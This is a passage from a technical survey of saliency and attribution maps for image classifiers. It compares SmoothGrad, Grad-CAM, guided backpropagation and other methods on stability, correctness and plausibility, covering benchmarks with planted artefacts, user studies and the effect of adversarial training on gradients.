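At x = 0, the raw slope is 2 and the smoothed slope is 1.135. The greatest rate at which the explanation changes falls from 100 to 13.5, so smoothing makes it more than seven times as stable. To compare the correctness of the two slopes, we can use each to predict how much f rises when x increases from 0:

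| Step | Actual rise | Prediction from the raw slope | Prediction from the smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001998 | 0.002000 | 0.001135 |
| 0.01 | 0.0184 | 0.0200 | 0.0114 |
| 0.1 | 0.0946 | 0.2000 | 0.1135 |

For a step of 0.001, the raw slope is almost exactly right, with an error about 500 times smaller than the smoothed slope's. For a step of 0.1, the raw slope is off by 0.105 and the smoothed slope by only 0.019. Even a slope of zero, which predicts no change, would do slightly better than the raw slope, with an error of 0.095. The smoothed slope becomes more accurate than the raw slope once the step exceeds about 0.017, a little less than the width of the noise.

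Whether smoothing costs correctness therefore depends on the size of the changes that the explanation is supposed to predict. If a tester perturbs the image with Gaussian noise, we can even work out the best amount of smoothing. According to Yeh and colleagues' formula for the map with the lowest infidelity, the best slope for random perturbations I is

E[I × (f(x) − f(x − I))] / E[I²]

For Gaussian perturbations, integration by parts turns this into the average slope at x − I. That is SmoothGrad with noise of the same width as the perturbations, and the result also holds for images with many pixels. In the ripple example, the best slope at x = 0 is 1.995 for perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.001, 1.135 for 0.02 and 1.000 for 0.1. Smoothing improves both stability and infidelity until the noise is as wide as the perturbations. Further smoothing still improves stability but worsens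 infidelity.

Xu-Darme and colleagues' scores fit this pattern, though they come from only one network and 50 photographs. Their CLE metric changes a photograph very little, and on adversarial copies the plain gradient had a lower error than SmoothGrad (0.11 against 0.15). The Deletion metric blacks out large parts of the photograph, and there SmoothGrad did better (3.81 against 5.84).

The calculation assumes an exact average, but in practice SmoothGrad averages a limited number of noisy copies. With 50 copies and fresh noise each time, two runs at x = 0 give slopes that differ by about 0.11 on average. The plain gradient changes by at most 0.1 over a step of 0.001, so SmoothGrad can look less stable for very small steps.

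### When smoothing improves both

Yeh and colleagues conclude that there need not be a trade-off at all, and they prove two theorems about smoothing. The first is that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed map is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original maps around the image. The second concerns correctness:

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original maps nearby

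C₁ is small if a perturbation has nearly the same effect on the score at every nearby image, compared with how badly the nearby maps predict that effect. C₂ is small if the errors of the nearby maps cancel when we average them. Smoothing is sure to help if the factor in front is below 1. (The paper allows C₁ to be as large as 1/√2, but the denominator is positive only if C₁ is below ¼.)

The ripple meets these conditions when the random perturbations have a standard deviation of 0.1. C₁ is then about 0.04 and C₂ about 0.05, so the theorem guarantees that smoothing cuts infidelity to at most 8% of the neighbourhood's average. For very small perturbations, C₁ approaches 1, because the gradients nearby predict the effects nearby almost perfectly and the only remaining source of error at x is the difference between the function there and at the points nearby. This is true of any plain gradient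 map. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for the small perturbations at which Tan and Tian's trade-off is most plausible, and the two papers don't contradict each other.

Yeh and colleagues also use large changes in their experiments. They replace the whole image with a noisy reference image for handwritten digits, and remove squares from the image for photographs. The table shows results for the plain gradient before and after smoothing. For the two sets of photographs, they multiply the gradient by the difference between the image and the reference. Lower values are better throughout the table, but infidelity isn't comparable between datasets.

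| Dataset | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improves both max-sensitivity and infidelity for every method and dataset. That is slightly too strong, because the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and guided backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet don't change to two decimals. The improvement in infidelity is large for digits but tiny for ImageNet photographs, where the map designed to minimise infidelity scores 0.04. The ImageNet results are better evidence that smoothing does no harm than that it makes maps more correct.

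In an appendix, they varied the amount of smoothing and found that infidelity first falls and then rises as smoothing increases, as in the ripple example. Moderate smoothing can therefore help even though heavy smoothing does harm.

They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained two classifiers on pictures that each contained an animal and a caption, one relying only on the animal and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people then looked at maps and judged whether a classifier used the animal or the caption. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but this gain in correctness was too small to be useful for the task. Accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, which is what guessing would give, and with 32 answers for each type of map, that is a difference of one answer. The map with the lowest possible infidelity reached 88%.

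### Distance from the raw gradient

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, ran a similar experiment and found a trade-off at every noise level σ. Their result differs because they measure fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map, so the plain gradient is perfect by definition and any change to it counts as a loss. They prove that the error is at most a constant times σ, and in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it rose steadily with σ. This is a sound measure of how far SmoothGrad moves from the gradient, but it can't detect the improvements that Yeh and colleagues found because it doesn't compare the map with the classifier's response to larger changes in the input.

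They also define stability differently, as how similar the maps for the same image are when networks are trained on different data. To test this, they split a million ImageNet photographs in half, trained a ResNet50 network on each half and compared the maps for the same test images. They used noise of 15% of the pixel range and averaged over 100 noisy copies.

| Method | SSIM without and with smoothing | Overlap of the top 500 pixels without and with smoothing |
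|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.163 / 0.227 | 0.061 / 0.122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.270 / 0.326 | 0.085 / 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 / 0.846 | 0.110 / 0.158 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 / 0.886 | 0.127 / 0.221 |

Smoothing doubles the overlap for the plain gradient from 0.061 to 0.122, but the overlap remains low. The two maps share about 57 of their top 500 pixels without smoothing and about 109 with it. Grad-CAM's maps are very similar by SSIM, though slightly less so with smoothing, but even they agree on few of the most important pixels.

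Ye and Farnia also prove upper limits on this kind of instability, and the limit for SmoothGrad falls as σ grows. They describe the improvement in their introduction as a factor of 1/σ, but in the theorem 1/σ has an exponent below 1, so the limit falls more slowly. A smaller upper limit also doesn't prove that the instability itself is smaller, so experiments are needed to test that.

They recommend less smoothing for a developer looking for faults and more for a scientist studying a disease, the same distinction Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola drew. In *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, Hancox-Li (2020) argues similarly, from philosophy, that robustness is desirable to the extent that we want explanations to reflect real patterns in the world. In the ripple example, a scientist who believes the true relationship is a straight line would want to smooth the ripple away.

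### Medians instead of averages

SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, so a few copies with huge gradients can dominate the result. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, therefore use medians instead. Their method, MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), works with any attribution method. It adds noise to the image several times, computes a map for each copy and collects the scores for each pixel.

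One version tests whether a pixel is important. Suppose a pixel scores above the tester's threshold in nine of ten maps. If its median score were no higher than the threshold, each map would exceed the threshold with probability at most ½, like a coin toss. The probability of nine or more heads in ten tosses is 11/1,024, about 1%, so the pixel counts as significantly important. The test doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. Another version computes a confidence interval for each pixel's median and averages only the scores inside it, which gives a smoothed map without the extremes.

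Gan and colleagues applied MeTFA to five methods for images, including the plain gradient, RISE and LIME. MeTFA made the maps more stable than SmoothGrad did. On ordinary insertion and deletion tests, correctness fell slightly for some methods. They also introduced "robust" versions of these tests, which also use noisy copies of the image. MeTFA's scores on the robust tests rose significantly.

The two results are consistent. MeTFA builds a typical map for the noisy copies, so we would expect it to do well on a test that uses them. Its robust scores suggest that the map describes the classifier's behaviour around the image, and its ordinary scores suggest that it describes the decision on the image itself slightly less well. Gan and colleagues summarise this as increasing stability while maintaining faithfulness, which is fair if the small loss of faithfulness doesn't matter to the user.

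### Smoothing as a low-pass filter

A low-pass filter removes rapid variation from a signal and lets slow variation through. Gaussian smoothing does this to the classifier's score by multiplying a ripple of frequency ω by e^(−ω²σ²/2). With σ = 0.02, a ripple with a frequency of 10 keeps 98% of its height, one with a frequency of 100 keeps 13.5%, and one with a frequency of 200 keeps 0.03%. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to compare attribution methods. It argues that the grain in a plain gradient map reflects the network's real dependence on rapid variation rather than noise, and that this dependence comes largely from the kinks in the network's ReLUs.

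They measure the grain by splitting a map into waves of different frequencies across the image and averaging the frequencies, weighted by the power of each wave. With S(ω) as the share of the power at frequency ω,

expected frequency = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

A low value means a smooth map. To measure correctness, they treat each method as computing the gradient of some smoothed surrogate f̃ of the classifier f. The explanation gap is the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the data:

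explanation gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

For most methods f̃ is unknown, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap as the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the method's map and that of the plain gradient. The table gives the expected frequency followed by this estimated gap, averaged over 1,000 images. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Method | Simple ReLU network, Imagenette | ResNet50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
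|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 / 0 | 0.263 / 0 | 0.222 / 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 / 0.104 | 0.247 / 0.017 | 0.221 / 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 / 0.007 | 0.253 / 0.010 | 0.221 / 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 / 0.090 | 0.294 / 0.031 | 0.222 / 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 / 0.097 | 0.133 / 0.130 | 0.181 / 0.041 |

Grad-CAM has the smoothest maps and the largest gap on both ImageNet networks. SmoothGrad's gap is about the same as Grad-CAM's on the simple network, but much smaller on ResNet50 and almost zero on the vision transformer, so the effect of smoothing depends heavily on the network. Networks trained with smooth activations instead of ReLUs produce less grainy maps to begin with, so methods that remove grain change those maps less.

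However, the estimated gap is a weak measure of correctness. If we flip a map from left to right, it marks the wrong side of the image, but its frequencies stay the same and its estimated gap is zero. Location is most of what a viewer learns from a map, although Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it an advantage that the measure ignores shifts and rotations. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a map is close to the gradient, but a large gap does show that the map is either grainier or smoother than the gradient. On ResNet50, for example, guided backpropagation has a gap because its maps are grainier.

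Even the exact gap would be measured against the plain gradient, which is the standard Ye and Farnia use. It would show how well a method describes the effect of very small changes. A method with a large gap could still be the better guide to what happens when someone removes the boat.

### Smooth maps and stable maps

Expected frequency measures how much the values vary within one explanation, while LIP and max-sensitivity measure how much an explanation varies between inputs. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) calls the first property smoothness and the second robustness.

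A map can be stable without being smooth. If a linear classifier's weights form a checkerboard of +1 and −1, its gradient is that same checkerboard for every image. LIP and max-sensitivity are therefore both 0, even though adjacent pixels have opposite signs. SmoothGrad leaves the map unchanged because it averages identical gradients. But blurring the map by averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels sets every value to zero, which destroys all the information in a correct map without making it more stable.

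A map can also be smooth without being stable. Grad-CAM's enlarged maps are always smooth, but they were among the least stable on Nishankar and colleagues' EfficientViT networks.

In real networks, the two kinds of smoothness are probably related. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that because neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar values, a network whose score changes sharply as pixel values change has a grainier gradient map. But their theorem covers only the highest frequencies and doesn't imply that blurring a map has the same effect as blurring the classifier.

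Some evidence suggests that removing high frequencies from maps can even make them more correct. In *Saliency strikes back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) filtered them out of maps from methods that use the network's internals, with a cut-off tailored to each type of network. This consistently improved the methods, making them competitive with slower ones that use only the network's outputs. Muzellec and colleagues regard the high frequencies as artefacts, whereas Mehrpanah and colleagues regard them as real behaviour of the network. Both could be right, because the network's output really does ripple as the input changes, and this ripple makes the slope at one point a poor predictor of the effect of a large change.

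## Why can a correct map look wrong and a wrong map look right?

Suppose a cancer centre prints the time in the corner of its X-rays and a general hospital doesn't. Most of the cancer cases come from the centre, so a network trained on images from both can learn to use the timestamp to predict cancer. If it does, a correct attribution map marks the corner. The map looks wrong because no doctor would look for a tumour there, but the developers need it because the network's test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

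Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* to ask whether attribution methods would reveal the timestamp. Researchers can't test this on ordinary datasets, because nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a network has learned. Several teams have therefore built datasets to which they add the predictive features themselves.

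### Artefacts planted in photographs of birds

A network may not use a planted feature, even if that feature predicts the label. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared maps between pairs of models and pairs of inputs, and found that some methods are more likely than others to mark features that don't matter. Zhou and colleagues counter that a network trained to recognise backgrounds can ignore a foreground object, even if the object always appears with the same background.

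Their own design rules this out by removing any link between the birds and the labels. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species, relabelled each photograph at random and added an artefact to every photograph with a positive label. The artefact was a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels or a watermark. A network that ignored the artefact therefore had practically no chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images, but 70 of 100 ResNet-34 networks reached it.

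For these networks, Zhou and colleagues measured what share of a map's importance fell inside the region where the artefact could appear. A correct map should score close to 100%, but none of the five methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did so consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. The region covered 40% of the image on average, so a map that spread importance evenly across the image would have averaged 40%.

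The methods often did especially badly on photographs without the watermark. A network can classify a photograph as negative because the watermark is missing, and a correct map then marks a patch of ordinary background, which looks very implausible. Zhou and colleagues suggest that masking methods such as LIME do poorly here because they can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one.

Part of SHAP's missing 31% may not be an error. High accuracy shows that the network's labels depend on the artefact, but its score could also depend on other things. Suppose a network's score is 10 with the watermark and −10 without it, plus a number between −2 and 2 that depends on the bird. The network's labels are always right, but a correct map of the score can put up to a sixth of the importance on the bird. Zhou and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a map should mark only what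 contributes to the network's accuracy.

The same ambiguity affects BlockMNIST, a dataset introduced in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021). Each image has a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, and only the digit determines the class. The gradients of normally trained networks highlight both halves. Shah and colleagues attribute the highlighting of the pattern half to other images in the dataset that have their digit there. The gradient is still right about small changes, because digit-like strokes in the pattern half could change the score. It is wrong only if read as showing which half determined the label, which is how most viewers would read it.

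### Evidence on the objects themselves

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains 3 to 10 simple objects, and a typical question asks what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For 39,761 of the questions, only one object matters. The network answers 98.2% of these correctly, so Arras and colleagues assumed it uses that object.

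They score maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's importance that falls on the target object. If the object covers K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the K top-ranked pixels that fall on it. The table also includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output score backwards and divides it at each layer according to what each unit contributed.

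| Method | Mass on the target | Mass on all objects | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

Grad-CAM scores poorly largely because its grid is coarse. For large targets, its rank accuracy rises to 0.55, the same as the plain gradient's. A difference in processing also lowers its mass accuracy. For the other methods, Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the colour channels and kept the best. For mass accuracy, the best way squared the values, which concentrated the maps. Grad-CAM has only one channel, so they left its maps unchanged.

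Arras and colleagues tuned the methods on the benchmark itself, so the other scores are also close to the best each method can do. Integrated Gradients scores 0.71 with a grey reference image but only 0.27 with the usual black one. SmoothGrad would lose at least 0.10 with the settings its creators recommend, which would leave it little better than the plain gradient. A developer working with ordinary photographs can't tune a method this way, because there are no known correct maps to compare against.

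Mass accuracy has the same formula as the energy-based pointing game. The formula measures plausibility if the region is where a person expects the evidence to be, and correctness if the region contains the evidence the network uses. In CLEVR-XAI the two regions are the same, because a person asked about the cyan sphere would expect the evidence to be there. A method that tends to mark whatever people find relevant would therefore do well on this benchmark for the wrong reason. Zhou and colleagues' artefacts avoid this problem, because few people would expect a blurred border to identify a bird.

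Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured what the network uses instead of assuming it. They rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, so they could remove a part and record how far the class score fell. The main weakness of such deletion tests on photographs is that the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. They avoided this by also removing parts from half of the training images, so the network was already familiar with birds that lacked a beak, for example.

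Their correctness metric compares the importance of the five parts in the map with the measured falls in the score. As in FASS, Spearman's coefficient runs from 0 to 1 here, so 0.5 means no relation. Converted back to ordinary correlations, the results for four methods on three networks are:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
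| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The 0.58 for RISE is the highest of any combination Hesse and colleagues tested. The methods rank differently on different networks, and Grad-CAM, which came last on CLEVR-XAI, comes first on VGG16.

The maps identify the important parts much better than they rank them. For a version of Integrated Gradients that ignores signs, keeping only the marked parts left 99% of VGG16's predictions unchanged, and removing those parts changed 97%, but the correlation with measured importance was only 0.38. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't reliably communicate relative importance, or that an attribution map is too simple a description of the network.

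Redundancy may explain some of this. If the tail and wings are enough to identify a species, removing the beak or the feet should hardly affect the score, and ranking parts by such small changes means little. The metric also removes only one part at a time, so like any test that does this, it can miss parts that substitute for each other.

Artificial datasets can't show how well a method works on real photographs. *AttributionLab* (2023), which describes another fully synthetic test, compares such tests to a laboratory where developers can examine a method before they use it. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend that developers on real projects first train a model that must use a known feature, and check that the planned method finds it, before explaining the actual model. For the X-ray network, this would mean adding a timestamp to the images and checking whether the map marks it.

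### How guided backpropagation copies the image

Guided backpropagation maps can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the classifier's decision. They are crisp and show recognisable outlines, but they barely change when the tester asks about a different class. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) found that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

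The analysis starts with an untrained network that has one layer of random filters. A filter is a small pattern of weights, which the network multiplies with the matching values in each patch of the image before summing the products. The ReLU lets the filter respond only if this sum is positive. The filters that respond to a patch therefore tend to resemble it slightly, and adding up enough of them reproduces the patch.

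For example, suppose a patch of two pixels has the values (1, 0), and a network has many copies of four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two filters respond to the patch, and they add up to (2, 0), a brighter copy of it. But each copy of a filter has its own random weight in the class score, positive or negative. The plain gradient includes copies with both signs, so they largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the copies with negative weights, and the rest add up to something close to the patch.

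Nie and colleagues prove that, with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map approaches the image itself. This happens for any class, because the weights of every class are positive about half the time. They estimate that at most about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are needed for an error below 0.1. The result also holds for deeper random networks, but it doesn't carry over directly to trained ones. Still, a trained VGG-16 behaved as predicted: guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for every class they tried, while the plain gradient gave very different ones.

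CLEVR-XAI seems to contradict the idea that guided backpropagation merely copies the image. The method put 58% of its importance on the target object and 72% on all objects together, so the target received about four fifths of the importance given to objects. A copy of the image would have spread that importance over all of them. Arras and colleagues conclude that the parameter-randomisation test, which guided backpropagation fails, is too far removed from real predictions to compare methods precisely.

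I think both results can be right. In Nie and colleagues' formula, guided backpropagation copies each patch of the image in proportion to the positive signal that reaches it from the layers above, so the fine detail that makes the map convincing comes from the image. In a random network that signal is about equally strong everywhere, so the whole image appears. If the upper layers select one object, its patches get most of the signal and the map shows mainly that object. Arras and colleagues note that an ordinary classifier processes an image in much the same way for every class until the last layer, whereas in their question-answering network the question affects the hidden layers. Guided backpropagation could therefore locate the right object in their network and still copy most of a photograph in VGG-16.

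### Plausible and stable at the same time

Some changes to a map make it look better and vary less, whether or not it becomes more correct. The simplest is to mix in something that never changes. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' study, the plain gradient had a correlation of 0.20 with human gaze, and a fixed central blob had 0.35. Suppose we give the two maps the same spread and average them. If they are unrelated to each other, the mixture has a correlation of

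(0.20 + 0.35)/√2 ≈ 0.39

with gaze, which is higher than either map alone and equal to SmoothGrad's score in that study. The mixture's LIP is half that of the gradient, because the blob contributes nothing to the change between images. Both properties have improved, but the added half would be the same for an untrained network.

Blurring a map can also make it more stable and more plausible but less correct. Each blurred value is an average of nearby values, so blurring two maps can't increase the Euclidean distance between them and usually reduces it. A blurred map usually matches a smooth gaze density map better too. But if the network uses a narrow watermark beside a bird, blurring moves some of the importance from the watermark to the bird.

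Grad-CAM maps look smooth because they are enlarged from a coarse grid. On a 7-by-7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a typical photograph, and bilinear interpolation blends the values between cells. Even 49 random numbers would produce soft, rounded patches if enlarged this way, so the smooth transitions don't show where within a cell the evidence lies.

SmoothGrad is different because its averaging can make a map a better guide to larger changes in the image. But Zhou and colleagues point out that its developers presented it as an improvement because the maps were less noisy and easier to read, and that it isn't clear whether correct maps should be smooth.

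### Is plausibility a proper goal?

These results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging a map's correctness by whether people agree with it. A benchmark that scores maps on how well they mark the bird gives a low score to a map that correctly marks the watermark and a high score to the blurred map. Zhou and colleagues add that a network and a doctor can reach the same diagnosis in different ways, so a map's agreement with the doctor is evidence only that the map is plausible.

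Yet explanations are for people, so a correct map still fails if nobody can use it. Dembinsky and colleagues call tests with people the "gold standard" for whether explanations help, but insist that researchers evaluate correctness separately. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP from *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy for participants to use.

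Zhang and colleagues go further and treat alignment with human annotations as a separate goal alongside faithfulness, because a network that diagnoses cancer should use the lesion and not an artefact. But this is a requirement for the network, not for the explanation. If the network uses an artefact, a better explanation should reveal it, which lowers the alignment score. A developer who chooses the explanation method with the highest alignment may therefore choose the one least likely to reveal the artefact.

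I would separate a map's legibility from its agreement with human expectations. It makes sense to make a map easier to read, for example by grouping scattered pixels into regions, as long as the grouping doesn't move importance to places that don't affect the network's output. Developers can reasonably try to train a classifier to match human expectations, but agreement is a poor goal for the explanation method, because explanations should also show when the classifier falls short.

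According to research that Dembinsky and colleagues review, people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. A plausible map could therefore increase people's trust without helping them judge the prediction.

### Do attribution maps help people?

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 320 lay participants. Each saw photographs with a ResNet-34 network's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some groups also saw an explanation. Two saw attribution maps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that give the class its highest score. A third saw maps from a salient-object detector, which does not use the classifier, and a fourth saw the three most similar training images with the same label. The table shows each group's average accuracy.

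| What participants saw | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the map that ignores the classifier helped participants about as much as Grad-CAM, and the training images helped significantly more than either. On Stanford Dogs, where participants had to distinguish 120 breeds, they did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or the training images than with the confidence score alone.

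The test was deliberately hard. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the images in the pool, half of them because of adversarial perturbations, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was on the dog photographs. The study also can't rule out small benefits. With about 32 people per group and a standard deviation of 8 points on ImageNet, it could easily have missed a real difference of less than about 4 points between two groups.

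Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results to reflect how often easy and hard cases occur among unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, the network alone, using a confidence cut-off, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. But people who saw the salient-object map also improved, so at least part of the gain had nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning. Perhaps any heatmap helps people find the object. On the dog photographs, the network alone was right 81.1% of the time, and every group of people who saw the confidence score did worse, with or without a heatmap.

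Three plausibility scores (the pointing game, IoU and a related localisation score) correlated poorly with the accuracy of the participants' decisions. This isn't surprising for dog breeds, since a map can outline the whole dog without helping a lay person tell one terrier from another. In a separate ImageNet test with 11 AI experts, the training images were also significantly more useful than Grad-CAM.

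Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger study with 1,150 participants and three real-world scenarios. Attribution methods helped people understand the system much more in some scenarios than in others. Colin and colleagues conclude that improving the scores of current methods isn't enough, and that people also need other kinds of information.

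Few studies have tested whether maps with better correctness scores are more useful to people. A small experiment by Yeh and colleagues with animals and captions gives some reason for optimism, since the map with the lowest infidelity helped people far more than the plain gradient did. Their participants had to work out what the classifier used, which is what a correct map should show. Nguyen and colleagues instead asked participants whether the label was right. To answer that, a participant also has to know what a lorikeet or a particular breed of terrier looks like, and even a perfectly correct map is of little help to someone who doesn't.

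## Can changing the classifier bring the three properties together?

Some researchers change the classifier rather than smooth its maps, so that a correct map may also be stable and plausible.

The classifier determines how much the correct maps of two similar images differ. If the classifier's score curves only gently, its gradient changes gradually, so a map can be both stable and correct. The classifier also determines whether a correct map is plausible. If the boat classifier recognised boats by their hulls, a correct map would mark the hull, as most people would expect.

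### How adversarial training cleans up gradients

At each training step, adversarial training searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the changed image. Researchers usually allow each colour value to change by at most ε (an ℓ∞ limit). An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the overall length of the change.

A linear score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why the type of limit matters. The worst change under an ℓ∞ limit lowers the score by ε × (|w₁| + |w₂|), and the worst change under an ℓ2 limit lowers it by ε × √(w₁² + w₂²). Suppose images of one class have the pixel values (2, 1) and images of the other have (−2, −1). Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 then separate the classes equally well, but they differ under attack:

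| Weights | Fall in score, ℓ∞ limit | Fall in score, ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ε | ε |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2ε | 0.89ε |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours the weights (1, 0), whose gradient map is zero at the weaker pixel, while training against ℓ2 attacks favours the weights (0.8, 0.4), which use both pixels.

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They prove that as the training set and the network grow and the attacks shrink at a matching rate, training approaches one of the most accurate classifiers possible, specifically one that keeps both the average sum of absolute derivatives and the network's complexity low. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training, not the standard form.

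The experiments used standard adversarial training on deeper networks. Even a small ε made the gradients sparser on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with little loss of accuracy. The number of near-zero derivatives could rise just because adversarial training shrinks all of them, but Hoyer sparsity, which ignores the overall size of the values, also rose. Hoyer sparsity didn't rise when training used ℓ2 attacks, which fits the linear example.

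A sparse map isn't necessarily plausible, so sparsity alone doesn't explain why people recognise objects in these gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes a reason. Some changes to a photograph, such as making a dog's ear slightly longer, produce another realistic photograph, but most, such as adding random speckles, don't. A classifier must respond to some realistic changes to tell the classes apart, but it can ignore speckles without losing accuracy. Robust training penalises responses to both kinds of change, so the classifier learns to ignore speckles, and its gradient then consists mostly of realistic changes.

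To test this, they compared the gradients of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the output of an image generator, which indicates how to make a noisy image more realistic. The gradients resembled this output more as the networks became more robust, up to a point. Past that point, the networks became insensitive to realistic changes too, and both the resemblance and accuracy fell.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee plausible maps. In Srinivas and colleagues' theory, an ideal classifier's gradient ignores the parts of an image that are statistically independent of the label. The water in the boat photographs isn't independent of the label, since nearly every boat is on water. An adversarially trained classifier may therefore still rely on the water and produce a cleaner map of it.

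The gradient of a robust network can also describe the effect of larger changes to an image. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) explain in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that the gradient at an image may point towards a class boundary that would exist only if the score stayed linear beyond the next kink. They prove that this gradient differs from the one at the nearest real boundary by at most the local LIP times the distance to that boundary. A low LIP therefore makes the gradient a better guide to what would change the label.

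On ImageNet, the average difference between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three robust ones. Robust networks have smaller gradients, which may explain part of this drop.

### An early comparison of robust and ordinary networks

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) found in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* that the benefit depends on the attribution method. They applied nine methods to 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Five were trained normally, five had the same designs but were trained adversarially, and two were ResNet-50s trained on a mix of normal and adversarial images.

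The evaluation excluded photographs whose object bounding box covers more than half of the image, which makes localisation harder to achieve by chance. Adversarial training significantly improved localisation for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It made no significant difference for Grad-CAM or for masking methods such as RISE and LIME.

The improvement came with a large drop in accuracy, from 76% to 56% for ResNet-50 and from 77% to 66% for DenseNet-161. The two networks with mixed training kept an accuracy of about 77%. Their maps located objects better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50 but less well than those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

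The study's deletion and insertion scores can't show whether the maps also became more correct. Adversarially trained networks did better on deletion and ordinary networks did better on insertion, whatever the attribution method. But adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.89 to 0.56, and lower confidence reduces the area under both curves. Across the networks, average confidence correlated at 0.88 with the average deletion score. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using either test to compare networks that differ in confidence.

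### Sparser maps with a worse stability score

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) also measured stability. For each of three datasets, they trained three versions of a network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a smoothing block. The block blurs each feature map near the start of the network, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the originals.

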